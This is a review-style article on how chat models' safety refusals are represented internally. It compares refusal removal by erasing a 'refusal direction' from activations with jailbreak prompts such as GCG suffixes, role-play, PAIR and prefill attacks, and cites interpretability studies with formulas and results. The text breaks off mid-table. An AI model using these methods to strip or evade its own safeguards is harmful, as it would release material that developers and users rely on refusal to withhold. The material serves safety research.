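# Removing refusal inside a language model and jailbreaking it with a prompt: how far the two are alike

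## Refusal training and the two ways it fails

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from what comes before it. A chat model, such as ChatGPT or Llama Chat, is a language model trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. This training also teaches it to decline some requests, such as one for a phishing email or for a way into a locked building. Researchers call this *refusal*. It is one of several safeguards against misuse, and people regularly get past it.

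People get around refusal training in two ways. A person who has a copy of the model can interfere with its internal computation. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, largely stopped 13 open chat models from refusing by erasing one direction from their activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. A person who can only type to the model can instead write a *jailbreak prompt*, an input that gets an answer to a request the model would otherwise refuse. The two methods produce much the same output, but it is harder to tell whether they work through the same internal process. Developers who fix one weakness would like to know whether the fix also covers the other. Most of the evidence comes from open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers, or weights, that training sets), and it is uncertain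 how far it applies to the largest closed models.

### How a chat model learns to refuse

Developers first train the network on a large body of web text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. This pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and has no consistent tendency to refuse. Some developers release both the base model and the chat model they made from it, as with Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat.

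A second stage of training produces the chat version, and *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) lists three usual methods for it. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on example instructions paired with good replies, some of which are refusals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare replies, developers train a scoring model on those preferences, and they then train the chat model to produce replies that score well. Direct preference optimisation uses the same kind of comparison but adjusts the weights without a separate scoring model.

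All three work on the model's outputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, notes that people specify how models learn but not what they learn. Nobody writes a refusal rule into the network. Training keeps whatever internal arrangement produces the right replies, and researchers have to find it afterwards. *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* (2024), the blog post that preceded the paper by Arditi and colleagues, suggests that fine-tuning builds little new circuitry and mostly nudges activations into regions that bring out the wanted behaviour. If so, the arrangement may be quite simple.

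Refusals are formulaic. Arditi and colleagues could detect them with a list of twelve stock phrases, including "I'm sorry", "As an AI" and "I cannot". For each model family, they needed only one or two tokens to cover the usual first word of a refusal, and they estimated the chance of refusal by adding up the probabilities of those tokens, without generating a reply. This works because the opening of a reply largely determines whether the model refuses. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) argues that training changes the model's behaviour mainly over the first few tokens of the reply. This is a weakness because a model that has begun to agree may well go on to comply.

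### The chat template

A chat model receives a conversation as one string of tokens. The software around the model marks who is speaking with a fixed *chat template*, which puts one marker before the user's instruction to open the user's turn and two after it, to close that turn and open the assistant's. Users normally don't see these markers. The markers after the instruction, called the post-instruction tokens, are the same whatever the user asks.

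The position of these markers matters because a token in these models can draw information only from itself and earlier tokens. Markers before the instruction therefore hold no information about it, while markers after it can draw on all of it. The later markers are also the last tokens the model processes before the first word of the reply.

Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, examined what happens there in six small chat models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families. They first studied attention heads, the components that carry information from one token position to another. Compared with a harmless instruction of equal length, a harmful one made many heads attend less to the instruction and more to the template tokens after it. A shift in attention need not affect the outcome, so the researchers then used *activation patching*. They ran the model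 on a harmful instruction, overwrote some internal values with values recorded from a harmless one, and measured how far the model moved towards compliance. Overwriting a few heads' values at the template positions moved it a long way, while overwriting values at the instruction positions did much less, even with many more heads.

That experiment used a probe as its measure, a simple classifier that predicts a property from activations, and probes can be misleading. But Leong and colleagues also generated full replies while overwriting only the template positions, leaving the harmful instruction unaltered. The models complied about as often as they did under specialised jailbreak prompts, and sometimes more often.

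Deleting the post-instruction tokens has a milder effect. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that refusals of plainly harmful instructions fell from 100 to 85.3 per cent in Llama-2-Chat 7B, from 98 to 81.3 in Qwen2-Instruct 7B and from 96 to 58.9 in Llama-3-Instruct 8B. Most refusals survived, so refusal cannot depend entirely on the template. Attackers can still exploit the template because, as *ChatBug* (2024) points out, malicious users don't have to follow the format that the model must follow.

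### The residual stream, directions and projections

Comparing an edited model with a jailbroken one requires some way to describe what is going on inside. The usual description goes back to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, keeps a running vector for every token, the *residual stream*. It begins as the token's embedding, a fixed list of numbers that stands for that token. Each layer then makes two additions:

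$$x^{(l+1)} = x^{(l)} + \text{Attn}^{(l)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}$$

Here $x^{(l)}$ is the vector at the start of layer $l$, the attention term adds information from this and earlier tokens, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) term adds the result of further processing at this token alone. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) compares the stream to a wide radio band, with each component sending and receiving on its own frequencies.

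A "frequency" here is a direction in the space of possible vectors. Many researchers hypothesise that models represent concepts as directions, and that how far a vector extends along a direction corresponds to how much of that concept is present. Published examples include directions for truth, sentiment and humour. The most common way to find a direction is by subtraction. For the *refusal direction*, researchers record activations at one layer and token position for a set of harmful instructions and a set of harmless ones, average each set, and take the difference.

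The *projection* of an activation $x$ onto a direction measures how strongly $x$ expresses that direction. If $\hat r$ is the direction scaled to length one, the projection is $\hat r^{\mathsf T} x$, the sum of the products of matching entries. Suppose the stream had only two dimensions and $\hat r$ were (0.6, 0.8). The activation (5, 10) would have a projection of 3 + 8 = 11, and so would the activation (13, 4). The activation (4, −3) would have a projection of zero, even though it is not itself zero, because it lies at right angles to $\hat r$. Real streams have thousands of dimensions, so activations with the same projection can differ in many more ways. Some studies instead report cosine similarity, which divides the projection by the length of the activation so that only the angle counts.

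A direction's name also may not describe what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues named the "refusal direction" for its effect, and accept that it might represent "harm" or "danger", or something with no simple name.

### The families of jailbreak prompt

One kind of jailbreak prompt is the adversarial suffix, a string, usually gibberish to humans, that an algorithm attaches to the end of a request. The best-known algorithm, GCG, adjusts the string until the model is likely to give an agreeing reply. It can fit a suffix to one request or search for a single suffix that works across many requests and several models.

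Other jailbreaks are written in ordinary language. Role-play prompts ask the model to play a character without restrictions, and persuasion prompts rephrase the request to include arguments for granting it. One hypothesis is that role-play works by changing the "persona" the model imitates. Such prompts can also be written automatically. In a method called PAIR, a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request based on the target model's replies.

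Another family of attacks disguises the request as code, so that it looks unlike the requests in refusal training. Many-example attacks fill the prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant always complies, and rely on the model's tendency to continue a pattern. In a *prefill attack*, the attacker starts the model's reply with words of agreement and lets the model continue from there. This skips the first tokens of the reply, where refusal training has most of its effect.

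Models also vary in which jailbreaks they resist. In tests by Leong and colleagues, one well-known hand-written prompt succeeded on 89.3 per cent of harmful requests to Gemma-2 9B and on none to Llama-3 8B, while PAIR succeeded on 94.3 per cent for Gemma and 56.6 per cent for Llama. A finding about one family of jailbreak in one model is therefore weak evidence for a claim about jailbreaks in general.

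### White-box and black-box access

Erasing a direction requires *white-box* access, meaning access to the model's weights and activations. A model's developer has this access, as does anyone who downloads a model with published weights, such as those in the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families. Customers of a closed model have *black-box* access, meaning they send text and receive text. Some services allow a little more, such as letting the customer write the beginning of the reply, which a prefill attack requires.

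An attacker needs only black-box access to use a jailbreak prompt, but may need more to make one. GCG uses the model's weights to calculate its changes to the suffix, so an attacker targeting a closed model would have to build the suffix on an open model and hope that it transfers. Arditi and colleagues describe the evidence on such transfer as unclear. White-box access also lets the attacker remove the *system prompt*, the developer's standing instructions at the start of the conversation. In some models, this prompt contributes a lot to refusal.

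### Four senses of "alike"

Whether removing refusal from the inside is like jailbreaking from the outside depends on what has to match.

Compared loosely by behaviour, the two methods are alike in that both make the model comply with requests it would have refused. Researchers usually measure this by the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which a judge finds that the model complied. The rate depends on what the judge looks for. When Arditi and colleagues asked an edited Llama-3 70B for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat, it replied that there is none and explained why. A judge that searches for stock refusal phrases would not count this reply as a refusal, but a judge that looks for harmful content would not find any, so the researchers report both scores.

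Similarity in internal signal is a stricter standard. It requires the projection onto the refusal direction to fall in a jailbroken model as it does in an edited one. This fall can be measured, but it might accompany compliance without causing it.

Likeness of causal route requires that the fall be the reason the model complies. Only intervention can settle that, and activation patching supplies the standard form. With $m$ as a measure of compliance and $r$ as some internal activation, the indirect effect of $r$ is

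$$m(x \mid \text{do}(r = r_{\text{patch}})) - m(x)$$

or compliance on input $x$ with $r$ overwritten, minus compliance on the same input left alone. If a jailbreak works by lowering the refusal signal, then restoring the signal during the jailbroken run should bring the refusal back.

The strictest way to compare prompting with editing is by the internal states each can produce. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* describes a prompt as a sequence of tokens from a finite vocabulary, each with a fixed embedding. There are therefore only finitely many prompts of any given length, and the unaltered weights determine the activations that follow from each one. Someone who edits activations directly can set them to any values, so it is an open question whether any prompt could put an intact model into the state that editing creates. If the two states matched at the final layer, the probabilities for the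 next word would be the same, but very different states can also lead to the same word.

An experiment by Zhao and colleagues shows how these senses can differ. They extract a refusal direction from the last post-instruction token and a *harmfulness direction* from the last token of the instruction itself. Adding either one to the model's activations can make it refuse a harmless question such as "how to kill the lights in my room?", so the two interventions match in behaviour.

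The researchers then appended a second question, asking whether the prompt could cause harm. An unmodified model answers no. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to yes, while adding the refusal direction left it at no. The "no" is a little ambiguous, since a push towards refusal might produce that word whatever the model represents about harm. The "yes" is stronger evidence, because a push towards refusal alone would not produce it. The two additions therefore raise different signals, cause refusal by different routes and leave the model in different states. The experiment gives no evidence that a typed prompt could produce either state.

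## How erasing one direction removes refusal

Arditi and colleagues removed refusal without retraining the models and without any examples of harmful answers. They computed the refusal direction from harmful and harmless instructions, deleted it from the residual stream while each model ran, and counted how many harmful requests the model still refused. They also added the direction while the model read harmless requests, to test whether it would refuse those too.

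### Computing the direction

The harmful instructions came from four public test sets and included requests for help with phishing and cheating in online exams. The harmless ones came from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions. The researchers used 128 instructions from each group to compute candidate directions and another 32 from each to choose among them. Chat models refuse nearly all harmful instructions like these and answer nearly all the harmless ones, so harm and refusal almost always occur together in this data.

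The refusal direction is a *difference of means*, which in symbols is

$$r_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmful}}} x_i^{(l)}(t) \; - \; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmless}}} x_i^{(l)}(t)$$

Here $x_i^{(l)}(t)$ is the activation at layer $l$ and token position $i$ when the model reads instruction $t$. Averaging within each group removes much of what is specific to a single instruction, such as its exact subject, and subtracting one average from the other removes what the groups share, such as being written in English. The resulting vector points along the direction in which the groups differ, and its length is the distance between the two averages. It includes anything that reliably distinguishes the groups, even if that is unrelated to refusal.

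Each combination of layer and post-instruction token yields its own vector, so a model with 32 layers and five such tokens has 160 candidates. Arditi and colleagues tested every candidate on the held-back instructions and kept the one whose removal most reduced refusal of harmful requests. To qualify, a vector also had to make the model refuse harmless requests when added, and leave its predictions on harmless requests almost unchanged when erased. They ruled out the last fifth of the layers because a direction found there might only stand for the word "I", which opens many refusals, and erasing it would only block that word. In 9 of the 13 models, the chosen vector came from the last token before the reply. The chosen layers were between about a quarter and a little over three quarters of the way through the network.

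This procedure selects a direction for its effect on refusal, so success on the selection data is weak evidence that it works. The researchers therefore tested the direction on instructions that were in neither set. They describe the method as a collection of heuristics that is probably not optimal, and their result as a proof that such a direction exists. Good candidates can also be scarce. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found that erasing most candidates disturbed other behaviour too much in many models, especially the Qwen 2.5 family.

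### Erasing the direction and adding it

*Directional ablation* sets an activation's projection onto the direction to zero and leaves the rest of the activation as it was. The edited activation is

$$x' = x - \hat r(\hat r^{\mathsf T} x)$$

The term in brackets is the projection. Multiplying $\hat r$ by it gives the part of $x$ that lies along the direction, and the formula subtracts this part.

If the activation is $x = (4, 3)$ and the direction is $\hat r = (0.6, 0.8)$, the projection is 2.4 + 2.4 = 4.8. The part of the activation along the direction is 4.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.88, 3.84). Subtracting it leaves the ablated activation (1.12, −0.84), whose projection is 0.672 − 0.672 = 0.

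Deleting the component once might not be enough, because later layers add to the residual stream and could write it back, and attention could bring it in from other tokens. Arditi and colleagues therefore apply the formula at every token and every layer, after both attention and the MLP, so that no part of the model can read anything along this direction. Anyone who has the weights can make the edit permanent, with identical effect, by changing them so that nothing writes along the direction (*abliteration*).

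The reverse test is *activation addition*:

$$x' = x + r$$

Another way to remove refusal is to subtract the difference-of-means vector at its full length. The subtraction applies to every token, but only at the layer the vector came from.

Suppose that in the two-dimensional example, harmful prompts have an average projection of 4.8 and harmless prompts an average of 1.0. The difference of means then has length 3.8, and the edits change a typical prompt's projection as follows.

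| Edit | Harmful prompt | Harmless prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8 | 1.0 |
| Ablation | 0 | 0 |
| Addition | 8.6 | 4.8 |
| Subtraction | 1.0 | −2.8 |

Addition moves a harmless prompt to exactly where harmful prompts normally are. Subtraction moves a harmful prompt to where harmless prompts normally are, but it also pushes harmless prompts to −2.8, far outside the normal range. Ablation puts every prompt at zero, which is not far below the harmless level of 1.0.

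Ablation also destroys information. A harmless prompt with the activation (1.72, −0.04) has a projection of 1.0 onto $\hat r$. Ablation turns this activation into (1.12, −0.84), the same vector it produced for the harmful prompt, because the two activations differed only along $\hat r$. Real activations also differ in thousands of other dimensions, which ablation leaves unchanged, so the model can still identify what the user asked.

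Ablation sets the projection to zero for every input, including questions about cooking. A jailbreak prompt that worked by making a harmful request look harmless to the model should lower the projection only to around 1.0.

Measurements on Llama-3 8B are consistent with this. Ablation and subtraction each reduced refusals of harmful requests to 1 per cent. Arditi and colleagues also measured the model's loss, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting a text, with and without each edit. They used replies the unedited model had written to harmless instructions. The loss was 0.195 with no edit, 0.213 with ablation and 0.441 with subtraction. They suggest that subtraction raises the loss more because it pushes the activations for harmless instructions into a region the model does not normally use.

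### Results in 13 chat models

The 13 models came from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families and had between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. Some developers had trained their models to refuse by fine-tuning on examples, and others by optimising for human preferences. Each model received 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a public test set whose ten categories include malware, fraud and harassment.

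The unedited models refused nearly all of these instructions, and ablation sharply reduced refusals. In Llama-3 8B, 95 of the 100 replies contained a stock refusal phrase before the edit and one did afterwards. A second model, which classifies text as safe or unsafe, rated 97 replies safe before the edit and 15 after. At least 14 of the edited model's replies were therefore rated safe without containing a refusal phrase, so counting refusal phrases somewhat overstates how much harmful material the edit releases.

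Ablation must act on something earlier than the choice of words, because the edited model can still produce the words of a refusal. When researchers asked an edited Llama-3 8B to repeat a sentence that the original model normally uses to refuse, it did so without difficulty.

The addition test used 100 harmless instructions from Alpaca, which the unedited models rarely refused. With the vector added, models began refusing them, sometimes with strange justifications. Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga because the poses could strain the body. It also declined to list some present continuous verbs, on the grounds that this would be illegal and unethical.

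Arditi and colleagues conclude that the direction is both necessary and sufficient for refusal. The two experiments are more convincing together, because general damage to the model could explain why ablation stops refusals, but not why adding the same vector produces fluent refusals of harmless requests. Still, the experiments covered only refusals of harmful requests, and the researchers caution that the result may not extend to larger or proprietary models.

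Newer models may be harder to edit this way. *Exploring the multi-dimensional refusal subspace in reasoning models*, a forum post, reports that ablating one direction often fails on recent models, especially those above 4 billion parameters, while ablating several dimensions succeeds. However, the worst result for ablating one direction, a success rate of zero, was on Llama 3.2 3B, which is below that threshold. The post is one writer's account and is weak evidence by itself, but more systematic studies also challenge the claim that a single direction controls refusal.

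### Different kinds of refusal

Models refuse requests for many reasons besides harm, such as missing information, a task that a text-only system cannot do, or an assumption that the model has a body. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) investigated whether such refusals share a direction. They assembled 11 groups of prompts and computed a difference of means for each in Gemma-2 9B, Llama-3 8B and Qwen 7B, using 32 prompts that called for refusal and 32 that did not.

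The directions differed a good deal. In Gemma, the directions for hate speech and for help with crimes had a cosine similarity of 0.92, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The general safety direction had a similarity of only 0.23 with the direction for questions that treat the model as a person, and 0.13 with the direction for incomplete requests. The 11 directions fell into two clusters, one for safety and content policy and the other for requests that the model could not understand or carry out. Chance variation in the prompts probably doesn't explain these differences, because directions computed from different samples of the same kind of refusal had an average similarity above 0.95.

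The difference also showed up when the researchers erased a safety direction from Gemma and tested it on prompts it had previously refused. It no longer refused any that involved hate speech, help with crimes or inappropriate topics, but it still refused between 34 and 45 per cent of the prompts in each of four other groups: those that were incomplete, unanswerable, unsupported or addressed to it as a person. Arditi's result therefore seems to describe safety refusals better than refusal in general. This restriction matters less for a comparison with jailbreak prompts, which also target safety refusals.

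Some single directions remove refusals across categories. In Gemma, none of the 11 directions derived from a single category overturned more than about 14 per cent of refusals in a mixed pool of prompts. A direction derived from a general sample of harmful prompts overturned 76 per cent in Gemma, 61 per cent in Llama and 87 per cent in Qwen. Joad and colleagues take the success of broadly sourced directions as evidence of a component shared across categories. In their main text, they attribute the best results to an equal mix of all 11 categories, but in their detailed tables those figures belong to other samples. Directions from equal mixes overturned less than 50 per cent of refusals on average in each of the three models, and the results varied widely with the prompts drawn. The shared component may be real, but finding it depends heavily on which prompts are used.

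Adding the directions produced more uniform results. On 200 prompts, half harmful and half benign, adding any of the 11 directions at high strength made Gemma refuse at least 92 per cent of each half. Joad and colleagues compare this to a single control knob. But at that strength the model refuses almost everything, which leaves little room for the directions to differ. At a lower strength, Gemma refused 91 to 99 per cent of harmful prompts and wrongly refused 38 to 82 per cent of benign ones, depending on the direction. The comparison can still hold if adding different directions at the same strength turns the knob by different amounts.

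The directions also affected how the models refused. When the researchers pushed Gemma along the direction for questions that treat it as a person, every refusal in their sample cited the model's own limitations, even though the prompts were harmful. Pushing it along the direction for incomplete requests mostly produced refusals that called the prompt unclear. This pattern was weaker in the other two models, where pushing along the first direction most often produced an ordinary safety refusal.

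Joad and colleagues looked for what the directions share using a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. For each kind of refusal, they ranked Gemma's features by how much more often they were active on refused harmful prompts than on answered benign ones. At each of three layers, any two of the resulting 1,000-feature lists shared at least 731 features. Part of this overlap comes from the study's design, since ten of the 11 comparisons drew on the same pool of benign prompts. The overlap still suggests that the directions are different mixtures of largely the same features, which would explain how they can point different ways and have similar effects.

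### Several directions for the same refusals

Wollschläger and colleagues questioned whether even safety refusals depend on a single direction. They found directions by optimisation instead of averaging activations. Their algorithm starts from a random vector and adjusts it towards three goals: erasing it should make the model answer harmful requests, adding it should make the model refuse harmless ones, and erasing it should leave replies to harmless requests unchanged. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, erasing these directions removed refusal about as well as erasing the difference-of-means direction.

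They then looked for whole regions in which every direction has these effects. The regions they considered are *cones*. A cone contains every combination of a few basis vectors $b_1, \dots, b_N$, all at right angles to one another, in which no vector has a negative weight:

$$\mathcal{R}_N = \Big\{ \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i \;\Big|\; \lambda_i \ge 0 \Big\} \setminus \{0\}$$

With two basis vectors, the cone is the quarter of a plane between them. To test a cone, the researchers drew 256 directions from it at random and ablated each in turn. They report cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested. The least effective directions became even less effective as the cone gained dimensions, particularly in small models. One plausible reason is that a larger model's residual stream has more room for separate directions. The stream has 5,120 dimensions in the 14-billion-parameter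 Qwen 2.5 and 1,536 in the 1.5-billion-parameter version.

A cone of refusal directions does not by itself show that refusal involves several mechanisms. Two directions at right angles can still influence each other because a transformer's layers are nonlinear. Wollschläger and colleagues showed this with a refusal direction at right angles to the difference of means. Erasing either one weakened the other in later layers, so both could be acting on the same mechanism.

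The researchers therefore introduced a stricter test, *representational independence*. Directions $\lambda$ and $\mu$ pass it if, at every layer $l$ considered,

$$\cos(x^{(l)}, \lambda) = \cos(\tilde x^{(l)}_{\text{abl}(\mu)}, \lambda) \quad\text{and}\quad \cos(x^{(l)}, \mu) = \cos(\tilde x^{(l)}_{\text{abl}(\lambda)}, \mu)$$

where $\tilde x^{(l)}_{\text{abl}(\mu)}$ is the activation at layer $l$ when the model runs with $\mu$ erased. In other words, erasing one direction must not change how strongly the activations express the other. In practice, the algorithm penalises departures from this rule, so the independence is approximate.

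Even under this constraint, Wollschläger and colleagues found several directions that controlled refusal. Erasing any one of them caused more compliance than erasing a random vector, although directions found later tended to be less effective. In Gemma 2 2B, compliance rose steadily as more of them were erased together, and erasing four or more had a larger effect than erasing the difference of means. Erasing several differences of means from different layers did not produce a similar improvement. The continued gains from erasing more of the independent directions suggest that they are not all versions of one signal.

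These results weaken Arditi's claim that the direction is sufficient for refusal. If erasing a different direction makes the model comply while the original signal stays about as strong as before, then the original signal is not always enough to produce a refusal. The results are easier to reconcile with the claim that the direction is necessary, since a process that depends on several parts can fail when any one of them is missing.

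The evidence for separate mechanisms has limits too. Wollschläger and colleagues optimised every direction towards the same target replies, which they acknowledge may have prevented them from finding fully distinct mechanisms. They had generated those replies using the difference of means, so the algorithm was optimising for directions with the same effects. They also enforced independence only at the last token of the prompt, so the directions might still interact elsewhere.

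Erasing one direction is often enough to remove safety refusals, but refusal probably depends on more than that direction. A jailbreak prompt could therefore succeed by weakening some other direction while the projection onto Arditi's direction stays high, and a researcher who tracked only that projection would miss the change.

### What the direction represents

A direction can control refusal without representing refusal. Suppose the direction represents harm, and a later part of the model produces a refusal whenever the direction is present. Erasing the direction would stop the refusals, and adding it while the model processes a harmless request would cause one. Both of Arditi's experiments would therefore give the same results even if the direction represented harm.

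The names researchers give this direction reflect the uncertainty about whether it represents harmfulness or refusal. Arditi and colleagues note that two earlier groups also compared harmful with harmless inputs and interpreted what they found as the model's representation of harmfulness. Wollschläger and colleagues call the difference of means a "harmfulness direction" when they introduce it. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) instead compares prompts that a model refused with prompts that it did not, using Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. This ties the direction more closely to behaviour, but if the refused prompts are mostly the harmful ones, the result will still mix harm with refusal.

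Arditi and colleagues found one sign in base models, which have not yet had chat training, that the direction represents more than refusal. They took the refusal direction from each of four chat models and measured how strongly the corresponding base model expressed it. The base models expressed it strongly on harmful instructions and weakly on harmless ones, much as the chat models did. If base models do not refuse, the direction must represent something else in them, which chat training later connects to refusal. But that premise may be wrong, because Joad and colleagues cite work by Kissane and others that found substantial refusal in base models.

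When researchers added the vector, Gemma's refusals described yoga as potentially harmful and verb lists as unethical, which also suggests that the vector changes what the model represents about harm. But stock refusals often contain such language, so a push towards refusing could produce it without changing that representation. In an experiment by Zhao and colleagues, adding their refusal direction made the model refuse a harmless question but did not make it describe the question as potentially harmful, which supports the second explanation.

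Prompts for which harmfulness and refusal don't coincide offer a better test. Joad and colleagues grouped prompts by whether they were harmful and whether the model refused them, then computed directions from different pairs of groups. The usual direction compares refused harmful prompts with answered benign ones. A second direction compares wrongly refused benign prompts with answered benign ones, which differ in refusal but much less in harm. If the usual direction represented refusal in general, the two should be similar. In Gemma, their average cosine similarity was about 0.10. It rose to 0.39 when the researchers built the usual direction from XSTest, a set that pairs unsafe requests with benign ones that resemble them. They conclude that the usual direction is specific to the contrast between harmful and benign prompts and doesn't represent refusal in general.

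Another of their comparisons, between harmful prompts that the model refused and harmful prompts that it answered, suggests that the direction does partly represent refusal. The direction from this comparison had a similarity of about 0.5 to 0.7 with the usual one, depending on the data. Some of that similarity is expected, because both directions are calculated using refused harmful prompts. The answered prompts may also have been milder or better disguised, in which case the comparison did not hold harm constant.

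The direction therefore probably mixes a representation of harm with a tendency to refuse, in proportions that may vary with the model and the examples used to compute it. Erasing the direction removes both, so it doesn't show which one mattered. A lower projection onto the direction in a jailbroken model is ambiguous for the same reason. It could mean that the model no longer represents the request as harmful, or that it still does but has a weaker tendency to refuse.

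## How jailbreak prompts lower the refusal signal, and how much that explains

If jailbreak prompts work the way ablation does, a successful prompt should lower the model's projection onto the refusal direction, and that drop should be why the model complies. Arditi and colleagues measured this drop for one adversarial suffix. Later experiments on small models tested whether changes in the projection cause changes in compliance.

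### One suffix in one small model

Arditi and colleagues tested Qwen 1.8B, the smallest of their 13 models, with a single adversarial suffix that jailbreaks it across many harmful requests. They ran 128 harmful instructions that the model refuses in three forms: as written, with the suffix appended, and with a random string of the same length appended. The random strings were a control, since any gibberish at the end of a prompt might affect the model. In each run, they recorded the activation at the last token before the reply and computed its cosine similarity with the refusal direction. For comparison, they did the same with 128 harmless instructions.

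The similarity was high for the plain harmful instructions and stayed high with a random string added. With the adversarial suffix, it fell to about the level of the harmless instructions. The drop in the refusal signal therefore depended on which string was added.

The researchers then looked for the components responsible. Each attention head adds a vector to the residual stream, and projecting that vector onto the refusal direction measures the head's contribution to the signal. They picked the eight heads that contributed most on harmful instructions. When they appended the adversarial suffix, these heads' contributions fell sharply. The heads normally attend to the harmful instruction, but with the suffix they attended much more to the suffix and less to the instruction. Random strings did not have this effect. Plausibly, these heads carry information about harm to the end of the prompt,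 and the suffix draws their attention away from the tokens that contain it.

In forum comments on the work, Arditi adds that the refusal signal falls only at the template tokens after the suffix, just before the model begins its reply. The signal stays high at the request's tokens because they come before the suffix, and the suffix cannot change activations at earlier tokens.

Ablation, by contrast, removes the signal from every token. At the end of the prompt, the two methods leave the projection at a similar level, because the suffix lowers it to the level of harmless prompts. According to Arditi, that level is about zero for most harmless prompts. But under a suffix attack, the request's own tokens still carry a strong signal that later layers can use.

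Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence covers only one suffix in one model. It is also observational, because they did not restore the signal during a jailbroken run to see whether refusal returned. They note that Zou and others had found that suffixes barely change a model's representation of harmfulness, so the fall in the refusal signal may reflect a weaker tendency to refuse more than a failure to recognise harm.

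The weakening of the eight heads in Qwen may not be enough to explain why the suffix works. Arditi reports that he and a colleague had earlier identified a set of heads in Llama-2 7B that could trigger refusal. The model still refused harmful requests when those heads were disabled, or when their outputs were overwritten with the outputs from a harmless prompt, so other parts of the model could evidently trigger refusal without them. If Qwen is similar, the suffix may also affect other components.

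### Personas and a learned axis

The effect of a jailbreak prompt also depends on the system prompt. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, kept each jailbreak prompt fixed and changed only the system prompt. Most of their experiments used five personas, each describing a personality trait such as openness or conscientiousness. Without a jailbreak, harmful requests had a success rate of zero on all seven models in every condition. But one attack that optimises a suffix succeeded on 2 per cent of requests to Llama-2 7B in its default configuration and on 58 per cent when the system prompt described a conscientious person.

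Park and colleagues then tested whether these differences matched an internal signal in Llama-2 13B. They ran 50 requests with the default prompt and 50 with each of the five personas, and recorded the activation at the last token before the reply. They trained a probe to predict from this activation whether the jailbreak would succeed, and used the probe's weights as an axis. Across the six conditions, the average projection onto this axis correlated with the success rate at 0.94.

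That correlation of 0.94 rests on six points, so by the usual approximation it is compatible with a true value from about 0.54 to 0.99. An appendix gives higher correlations, of 0.95 to 0.98, but their p-values match a calculation with only five points. The success rates are also imprecise, because each is based on only 50 requests. They ranged from 6 to 38 per cent, or 3 to 19 requests. When the researchers reworded the agreeableness persona in ten ways without changing its meaning, the success rate averaged 18.4 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for the original wording.

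A bigger problem is that the result is partly built into the method. The researchers trained the probe to give successful jailbreaks higher values than failed ones, and it separated them almost perfectly, so conditions with more successes will have higher average values almost automatically, whatever the probe's axis represents. The axis is also not the refusal direction, since it comes from comparing successful and failed jailbreaks.

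In a more informative test, Park and colleagues applied the same axis to 15 new system prompts, which were role descriptions that users had shared online, such as "English Tutor" and "Backend Engineer". The correlation with the jailbreak success rate fell to 0.61, so the axis accounted for a little over a third of the variation among these roles. They conclude that the axis predicts jailbreak outcomes, but do not claim that it causes them.

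### Models that differ only in their pretraining run

Correlations across prompts can also mislead because a milder request may produce both a weaker refusal signal and more compliance, even if the jailbreak itself has no effect on the signal. One way to avoid this is to give the same prompts to two models and check whether differences in their refusal signals go with differences in their compliance.

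Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) had suitable models for this. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, they mainly asked whether two models with the same data and the same safety training would be vulnerable to the same jailbreak prompts. They started from 75 base models with 1 billion parameters each, three for each of 25 pretraining datasets. The three models for a dataset differed only in the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the data. The researchers then gave every base model the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order each time, which produced 150 chat models.

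Each chat model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. A model's *vulnerability* on a prompt is the share of its coherent replies that a judge model does not label as refusals. The list of these shares is the model's *vulnerability profile*, and the correlation between two profiles measures how much the same prompts tend to work on both models.

Twenty replies per prompt leave some random error, which lowers the correlation even between identical models. Chang and colleagues corrected for this with a standard formula:

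$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{\rho_a\,\rho_b}}$$

Here $r$ is the raw correlation, and $\rho_a$ and $\rho_b$ are the reliabilities of the two profiles. The researchers estimated these reliabilities by comparing one half of each model's replies with the other half. All correlations between profiles below include this correction.

Two chat models from the same base model, which the researchers call twins, had an average correlation of 0.984. The average was 0.811 for models from separate pretraining runs on the same dataset, and 0.779 for models pretrained on different datasets. Most of the drop therefore came from separate pretraining, and using a different dataset added little. Out of 91 jailbreak templates, the one that worked best on a model also worked best on its twin in 67 per cent of cases, but it worked best on a separately pretrained model in only 27 per cent. The models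 in each of these comparisons had the same safety training. When the researchers changed the safety data for a single base model, the correlation between the resulting chat models was only 0.558.

Separately pretrained models given the same safety training differ in which jailbreak prompts they resist. If those prompts succeed by lowering the refusal signal, differences in the signal should explain the differences in vulnerability.

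### Erasing the direction in the twelve models

To test this, Chang and colleagues studied three base models from one dataset, each with four versions of the safety training, for twelve models in total. They computed a refusal direction for each model much as Arditi and colleagues did, then erased it by editing the weights.

| | Before ablation | After ablation |
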